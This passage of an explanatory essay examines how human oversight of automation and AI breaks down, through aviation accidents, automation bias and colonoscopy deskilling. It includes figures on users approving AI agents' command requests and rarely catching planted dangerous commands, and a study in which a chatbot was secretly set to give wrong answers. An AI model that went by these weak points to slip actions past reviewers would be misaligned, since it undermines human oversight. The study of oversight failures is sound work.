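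The average conceals a large difference between tasks. If people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46. If the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered its performance, with a $g$ of −0.54. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, and two of them illustrate this well:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
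| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves rather than an AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has mistaken one species for another, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This fits the finding in medicine that judging a diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making one.

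This pattern also makes the argument for human control harder to apply as models improve. The experiments end in mid-2023, and AI systems have since become much stronger at many tasks. If the pattern still holds, there will be fewer tasks where people improve on the AI. But it may not hold for systems that can discuss a case with the person, since most of the older experiments only showed people an answer. The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose among fixed options. They did somewhat better than either alone when people created something, though that gain could be due to chance.

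*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds that only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case. A typical participant had no practice and worked through about 30 cases in one session. Under those conditions, people can learn little about when the AI tends to be wrong, so most of the experiments did not give them the opportunity to learn that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

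Results were better with feedback (estimated $g$ of 0.12) than without it (−0.17). The plausible range for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.69, so this is weak evidence. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. In those experiments, $g$ was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the range for the 0.30 estimate still includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the experiments with feedback may have caused the improvement.

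If feedback does help, many real jobs make this skill hard to learn. A loan officer, for example, waits years for some outcomes and never sees others. For a new kind of case, nobody has any feedback at first.

### Changing a sales forecast

Companies that sell goods get feedback within weeks, and their staff routinely adjust computer forecasts. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Staff had changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer.

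At three of the companies, these changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will want to know why if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters usually make one only when they have reliable information, for example about a coming promotion. Many of the small changes seemed to be tweaks by people who wanted to show they were doing their job.

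The forecasters had to be able to defend a large change, which probably screened out many disagreements that were only noise. The nurse in the hospital example changed the prediction whenever her own number was far from the model's, whether or not she could say why. This difference may explain why the forecasters' results seem to contradict the hospital example, where a large disagreement was a bad reason to override the model.

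The direction of the change mattered too. More than a third of the upward changes at the three companies were in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company then sells 580. Fildes and Goodwin put this down to the forecasters' optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The formal condition assumed that a person's noise averages zero, which wasn't true here. But steady optimism is easier to handle than random noise, because a company can measure and correct it.

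At the fourth company, a retailer, upward changes by staff raised the error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent the shops from running out, which is higher than expected sales. They had never defined what they meant by a forecast, so the error rate was calculated as if these estimates were predictions of sales.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure when everyone agrees on what a forecast is. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops where an algorithm managed the stock. Letting merchants override the sales forecasts it used raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with full automation. Changes in accuracy didn't always lead to changes in profit, which makes sense if an error on one part costs far more than an error on another. The merchants changed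 only the forecast, and the algorithm still calculated how much to order, so they could contribute what they knew about a product without having to combine it with everything else.

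## Automation and failures nobody anticipated

A company can check within weeks whether its staff improve a sales forecast, but an operator in a nuclear plant or a cockpit may work for decades and meet only one serious fault that she has never practised. Such faults are much of the reason for keeping her there, since automation usually handles ordinary days well. Autopilots and reactor controls mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, not patterns learned from data. But they have a similar limit, because engineers can write rules only for situations they have thought of.

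### Why nobody can list every failure

Engineers can consider what happens if each part of a machine fails, but combinations of failures are harder to check. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three. Most are harmless, but nobody can examine them all to find the dangerous ones.

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents on this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His main example was the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps couldn't help because someone had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Cooling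 water escaped for over two hours. The operators cut back the emergency supply because another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, and part of the core melted.

Each of these faults was fairly ordinary. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It had *interactive complexity*, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways that nobody had planned and the operators couldn't see. It also had *tight coupling*, meaning that one event followed another too quickly for anyone to work out what was happening. A university is complex too, but its staff usually have time to sort out a timetabling error. Dam operators have less time, because a dam is tightly coupled, but they can predict where the water will go. Perrow thought that some accidents were inevitable in a system with both properties, and in that sense normal.

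He also warned that safety devices add parts to a system, and therefore more interactions between parts. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow's two properties, complexity and coupling, are hard to measure. He placed industries on a chart by his own judgement, and in 1999 the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had given no criteria for others to do the same. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some complexity and some coupling, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Perrow also accepted that most accidents don't involve unexpected interactions, so his theory applies to only a small share of them.

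Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that by Perrow's account should have had frequent accidents but had few. On the US Navy's aircraft carriers, jets landed about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck. The crews trained constantly and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. When things went wrong, they let whoever knew most about the problem decide, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

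The Berkeley group chose these organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show whether less successful ones had the same habits. A good record can also be partly due to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. These weapons have never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the wrong alarm to sound, ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

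Carrier crews also practise the dangerous part of their job every day, an advantage many operators lack. It is harder to prepare for a fault that almost never happens, especially if the automation hides it until late. The engineer David Woods uses *brittleness* for a sudden collapse in performance when events push a system past what its designers prepared it for. An autopilot may hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing, correcting a little more each minute, and then disconnect when it can't correct any further, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly an unbalanced aircraft. Because the autopilot performs perfectly until then, its record gives no sign of how near the limit is. Driverless taxis that stopped in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut are another example of brittleness.

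Woods argues that every system has such limits because its resources are finite and the world keeps changing. When a system reaches its limits, something has to respond in ways the plan did not cover, and designers usually leave that to the operator.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this operator is likely to be badly prepared. Her argument, which draws on control rooms and cockpits, goes roughly as follows:

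1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can specify. She keeps whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
2. Most of the time, she now only watches. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so designers add alarms. Somebody then has to notice if an alarm fails.
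3. Her skills fade because she doesn't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. After a long time spent watching, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner.
4. She doesn't have an up-to-date picture of the process. People who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build one up.
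5. She has to take over when something is wrong and the usual actions may not work. She therefore needs more skill and less work than an average operator, but she is likely to have less skill and more work.

The operator can't easily check the automation either. If a computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, she can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

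Bainbridge recommended training operators on simulators and giving them regular periods of manual control. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need to learn general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover everything, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. She would let a machine shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft can't be shut down in flight.

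Her paper is five pages long and doesn't estimate how often these problems cause harm. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the problems persist. Researchers have also tested individual steps in her argument, including the loss of skill.

Mica Endsley tested the fourth step. She studied *situation awareness*, or noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In an experiment published in 1995, she and Esin Kiris had people make decisions about a car journey with an expert system that did none, some or all of the deciding. When the system failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide than people who had worked without it. They had noticed the facts about as well as the others but understood them less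 well. The effect was smaller when people had kept part of the decision. A single session is too short for skills to fade much, so the delay probably came from watching instead of deciding. The task was much simpler than flying.

Pilots can also lose track of what the automation is doing. In a study published in 1994, Nadine Sarter and Woods gave twenty airline pilots a simulated flight with tasks that tested their understanding of the automation. Most of the difficulties arose because pilots lost track of its *mode*, the setting that determines what it will do, or had gaps in their knowledge of how it worked. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators thought the pilots had probably entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, that entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times as fast.

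### Air France 447

Many of these problems appeared together on Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed two years later. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

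The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, close to the highest altitude it could reach at that weight. The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control soon followed. The flight computers switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

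The less experienced copilot was flying. He moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, much as Bainbridge expected of an operator out of practice, and pulled the nose up. After 11 seconds the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds", so they had noticed the problem. But the aircraft was already climbing, at one point at about 7,000 feet per minute while losing speed. The other copilot noticed and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

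The left speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell and hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The BEA simulated the first part of this sequence with nobody touching the controls. The aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but its altitude would hardly have changed, so for most of the first minute the pilot's actions were a bigger danger than the fault.

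The displays gave the crew little help. The computers' check for events such as ice in several probes worked, but it produced no message that the speeds were unreliable. Instead, a screen called ECAM, which lists faults and the steps for handling them, showed consequences such as the loss of the autopilot. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast.

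Two guidance bars, which show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Before the fault, they had been set to hold the aircraft's altitude, but when the stall warning began, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode, and the BEA thinks the pilot flying the aircraft may have followed the bars. Sarter and Woods had described this kind of confusion.

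The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected. Just as the captain returned, the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. The system treats its readings of the wings' angle as invalid when the measured speed is very low, as it was by then. When the pilot later began to do the right thing by pushing the nose down, some readings became valid and the warning started again.

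Blocked speed probes were a foreseen failure. A procedure existed for unreliable speeds, and all three pilots had practised it in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. But the exercise simulated the failure shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots recalled that it produced no fault messages. In the terms used earlier, the pilots' training data came from a different distribution, with different conditions and symptoms. The BEA suggests that the pilot may even have remembered the nose angle for a stall warning at take-off, about 12.5 degrees, which was far too steep at cruising altitude.

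Other crews had lost their speed readings at cruising altitude in the A330 and the similar A340. According to the BEA, none of them had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speeds, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. None of those flights crashed, so this crew's confusion alone can't explain the crash.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board took off from Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes later, at 7,000 feet, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes what followed.

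Fragments of the engine damaged about 650 wires. One bundle ran along the front of the wing and another under the fuselage, and the second contained backups for some of the systems in the first. Two apparently separate systems had therefore failed together, as Perrow would have expected. The damage exceeded the predictions in the official guidance for aircraft designers, and the engine had not behaved as its manufacturer expected from its design and testing. This failure came much closer than a blocked speed probe to being one that nobody had anticipated.

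ECAM first showed that the engine had overheated, then produced a stream of other messages. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings. The pilots found that they could still control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, so they asked to circle near the airport while they dealt with the messages, which took about 50 minutes. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because two extra captains were there for a check flight and a second officer as relief. The autopilot flew the aircraft while they worked.

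The second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. When messages about the fuel system appeared, the crew overrode the automated system and decided not to transfer any more fuel, because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. They based this decision on information the automated system didn't have, and they had time to collect it.

The pilots also had to work around a program that calculates how much runway an aircraft needs. When they entered nine failed systems and the maximum landing weight, the program gave no result because it added a safety margin for each failed system, which made the required distance longer than the runway. For an aircraft above the maximum weight, it added the margin only once. When the pilots entered their true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, the program therefore calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

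The aircraft landed 1 hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody on board was hurt. The damage had also left the crew unable to shut down one of the other engines, and firefighters had to stop it with foam about three hours after the landing.

The pilots don't deserve all the credit. Airbus later reproduced the damage in a simulator, and the ATSB concluded that the aircraft still had enough working systems to fly safely. Airbus also calculated that, with full braking, the aircraft could have stopped in 2,300 metres of the 4,000-metre runway.

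### What two flights can show

Everyone died on the flight with the smaller fault, and nobody died on the other. This fits Bainbridge's argument that an operator needs time to understand what is happening, but the flights differed in many other ways.

| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Wrong speed readings for about a minute | Burst engine and about 650 damaged wires |
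| Autopilot | Disconnected at once | Worked for most of the flight |
| Time to understand the problem | Less than a minute before the stall | More than an hour before landing |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Two, with the captain resting | Five |
| Conditions | Night, in cloud, near the altitude limit | Daylight, clear weather, 7,000 feet |

Two flights are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they can disprove sweeping claims. Air France 447 shows that a qualified crew can turn a brief fault into a disaster, and Qantas 32 shows that pilots used to heavy automation can handle a failure their training never covered. Neither flight shows how often such things happen. People remember these two because of how they ended, while few have heard of the crews who lost their speed readings for a minute and continued to their destination.

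Judging whether automation makes flying safer requires comparing accident rates with and without it. Suppose 10 million flights without automation would have 20 fatal accidents, and automation prevents 18 of these but causes three new ones by handing control to unprepared pilots. Investigators would correctly trace three of the five remaining accidents to automation, even though it had reduced the total by three quarters.

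Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Cockpits became much more automated over the same period. Computerised navigation and screens spread during the 1980s, and the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988 with computers that limit what a pilot can make the aircraft do. Airbus statistics show lower rates of fatal accidents in the more automated generations of jets, including fewer crashes from loss of control in the newest.

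Airbus sells the newest kind of jet, though, and automation was not the only change. Engines became more reliable, new instruments warned pilots about mountains and other aircraft, and airlines trained crews to work together better. The rates make it hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from automation.

A falling average can also hide a new danger. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

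These rates measure pilots and automation together. No airline carries passengers in jets without pilots, so there is no accident rate for automation alone. Accident statistics also leave out flights where a pilot corrected a fault before it caused harm.

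## Over-reliance and loss of skill

An airline pilot who misses a fault may die, and airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators. Most people who check a machine's work have less at stake and less training. A clerk who reviews automated benefit decisions can approve them without looking, or she may look carefully but no longer have the skill to see what is wrong. In both cases her employer can still say that a person checks every decision.

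### Omission and commission

A person who relies too much on a machine can make an *error of omission*, which means failing to act because the machine didn't report a problem, or an *error of commission*, which means following the machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students had to watch a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them the gauges were always right but the aid was not. When the aid did not flag a problem, students with the aid responded about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

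Adults in a real car can make the same error of omission. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

### Answers from a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot gives bad reasons for its answers. The study, at the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

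In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
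| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The 14-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm.

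Relying on the chatbot also made some sense. It added 25 points when it was right, so if people always treated chatbots this way, one that was right more than about 36% of the time would raise their average score. But people were poor at checking its answers and didn't seem to know it. Those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

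### A recommendation as cover

People may also follow a machine after thinking about the case, because following it is safer for them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found evidence of this among bail judges in Kentucky. The judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. From June 2011, if the predicted risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail. The predictions stayed the same, and Albright could use high-risk cases, which got no such recommendation, for comparison.

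The algorithm's recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in cases close to the cut-off, according to Albright's abstract, published with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The 2024 draft put the increase at about 50%. The recommendation should have had no effect if judges had used the algorithm only to learn about risk.

Her explanation is that the recommendation lowered the personal cost of a mistake. Let $p$ be the chance that a defendant will commit a crime or miss his court date, $m$ the cost to the judge if he does so after a lenient decision, and $d$ the cost she attaches to setting money bail. She is lenient if

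$$p\,m<d,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p<\frac{d}{m}.$$

If $d$ is 1 and $m$ is 5, she is lenient below a risk of 20%. If the legislature that issued the recommendation takes a fifth of the blame, $m$ falls to 4 and her cut-off rises to 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk now avoids money bail, although nobody's estimate of his risk has changed.

The data fit this account, but they don't show why judges followed the recommendation. Some may have read it as a statement of what the legislature wanted, and followed it out of duty. Judges with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, so the gap in leniency between white and Black defendants with identical scores grew.

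If Albright is right, making a judge think harder about a case won't stop her from deferring to the machine. She may have already thought about it and concluded that disagreeing with the machine is a risk to her career.

### Approving an agent's actions

A bail judge sees one recommendation for each case, while someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions in a day. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

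Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did nothing, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

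Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this, since it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They would have added little to the automated check, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

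Users behave differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole job, and they reject 39% of plans. Some users who reject a plan have probably just changed their minds about what they want. But it is better to ask users about a plan than about a single command, because they know what they want from the job, and a command on its own may mean little to them.

Experienced users approve fewer of an AI agent's individual steps than beginners do, but their oversight may be no worse. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often.

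Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against repeated approvals in an interview with The Register in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he expects people to do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to nurses who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding. He gave no measurements, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits his description. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents, and that customers can run more of them if nobody has to approve each action.

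According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after internal documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted code changes. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents had directly involved AI tools. Like a user who reads a plan, a senior engineer who reads a finished change has a more meaningful task than a user who clicks through commands.

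### When errors are rare

Reviewers also do worse as the machine improves, because errors become rarer and people are more likely to miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

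As an illustration, suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when one decision in ten is wrong, but 40% when one in a thousand is wrong. In both situations she rejects 1% of the correct decisions.

| Per 10,000 decisions | One in ten wrong | One in a thousand wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 900 | 4 |
| Errors she misses | 100 | 6 |
| Correct decisions she rejects | 90 | 100 |
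| Decisions she reads for each error caught | 11 | 2,500 |

The better machine is still much safer, since 6 errors get through instead of 100. But a company that tested the reviewer on a batch with many errors would expect her to miss 1 of the 10 errors, and she misses 6. She also rejects 25 correct decisions for every error she catches. The company would be better off without her, even if her time were free, unless an error does more than 25 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

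The last comparison assumes that she rejects 1% of correct decisions. Wolfe and his colleagues later found that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, so their false alarms fall too. If she rejected only 0.2% of correct decisions, she would make about 20 wrong rejections for the four errors, and review would be worthwhile at a ratio of 5 instead of 25.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

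Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they don't use. This is more worrying than inattention, because effort alone won't bring those skills back. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been working for 28 years on average.

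They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may explain the fall in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. The earlier examinations took place mostly in autumn and the later ones mostly in winter. The later patients were also about three years younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower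 in the later examinations. This adjustment treats a patient of 61 like one of 85, so it may not remove all of the effect of age.

Another possible explanation is luck in the first period. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. One would expect this if some centres had had an unusually good autumn, but luck would explain the overall fall only if the four centres taken together had been lucky.

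Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something learned over 28 years. They may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark a spot, and looked less actively when it was off. The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but there were too few to rule out a substantial change.

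A later study in Norway found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
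|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their improvement, but three of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The difference between the first and last phases almost disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the examinations, so these doctors neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

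The study by Pedersen and colleagues doesn't refute the Polish result. Its plausible range for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study didn't count very small adenomas, so doctors could have missed more of those without affecting the figures. And the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests that they hardly relied on it and so had little to lose when they stopped using it. A stronger test would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then compare how well they do without it.

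### Remedies and their costs

Employers can try to prevent over-reliance in several ways, and each of them takes time, money or useful advice away from somebody.

**Judging first.** A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the machine's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer didn't make the task take longer, so the drawback is mainly that people reject some good advice. Suppose it makes a reviewer reject an extra 20% of the machine's wrong answers and an extra 5% of its right ones. If the machine is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she avoids 10 errors and rejects about 48 correct answers. If it is right 70% of the time, she avoids 60 errors and rejects 35 correct answers.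 The method therefore suits weaker machines better, but with any machine an employer can use the recorded answers to check whether a reviewer's own judgement is getting worse.

**Forced delays.** In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to wait before seeing its suggestion, some had to decide first, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, the designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. A 30-second delay on each of 100 daily requests from an agent would also take 50 minutes a day, and users who find this unbearable can usually switch the requests off. In June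 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started in a mode that skips them.

**Planted errors.** Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a weapon to the image of a real bag, then tell the screener it was a test. Wolfe and his colleagues found in 2007 that short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare targets afterwards. In the illustrative example, a company would have to add 1,100 errors to the 10,000 decisions to make one in ten wrong. The reviewer would have 11% more to read, but if this restored her catch rate to 90%, she would catch nine of the ten real errors instead of four. She would probably also reject more correct decisions.

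Planting errors doesn't always work so well. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but this wasn't enough to stop people from following a wrong one. Like simulator training, planted errors are also limited to those somebody has thought of beforehand.

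**Unaided practice.** Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how precisely pilots flew by hand. The researchers didn't assign anyone to practise more, so the study can't show how much a given amount of practice would help. Practice also has to cover the skills that need it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised it. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

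After the Polish doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

Practising without AI also has a downside for patients, if the AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. With that improvement, a hospital that did one examination in five without AI would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients per 1,000 than if it always used AI. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more polyps with the AI, the difference would be close to zero.

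## Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewers do worse when they have to read thousands of correct decisions to find a few wrong ones. An employer could send them only the cases where a person is likely to help, but if a formula picks those cases, it too relies on past records.

### When a guess is too risky

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject a doubtful one instead of guessing. Let a wrong answer cost 1, and let $c$ be the cost of a referral on the same scale. The model's best guess is wrong with probability $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$, so this is also the average cost of letting the model decide. The machine should therefore refer the case when

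$$1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)>c.$$

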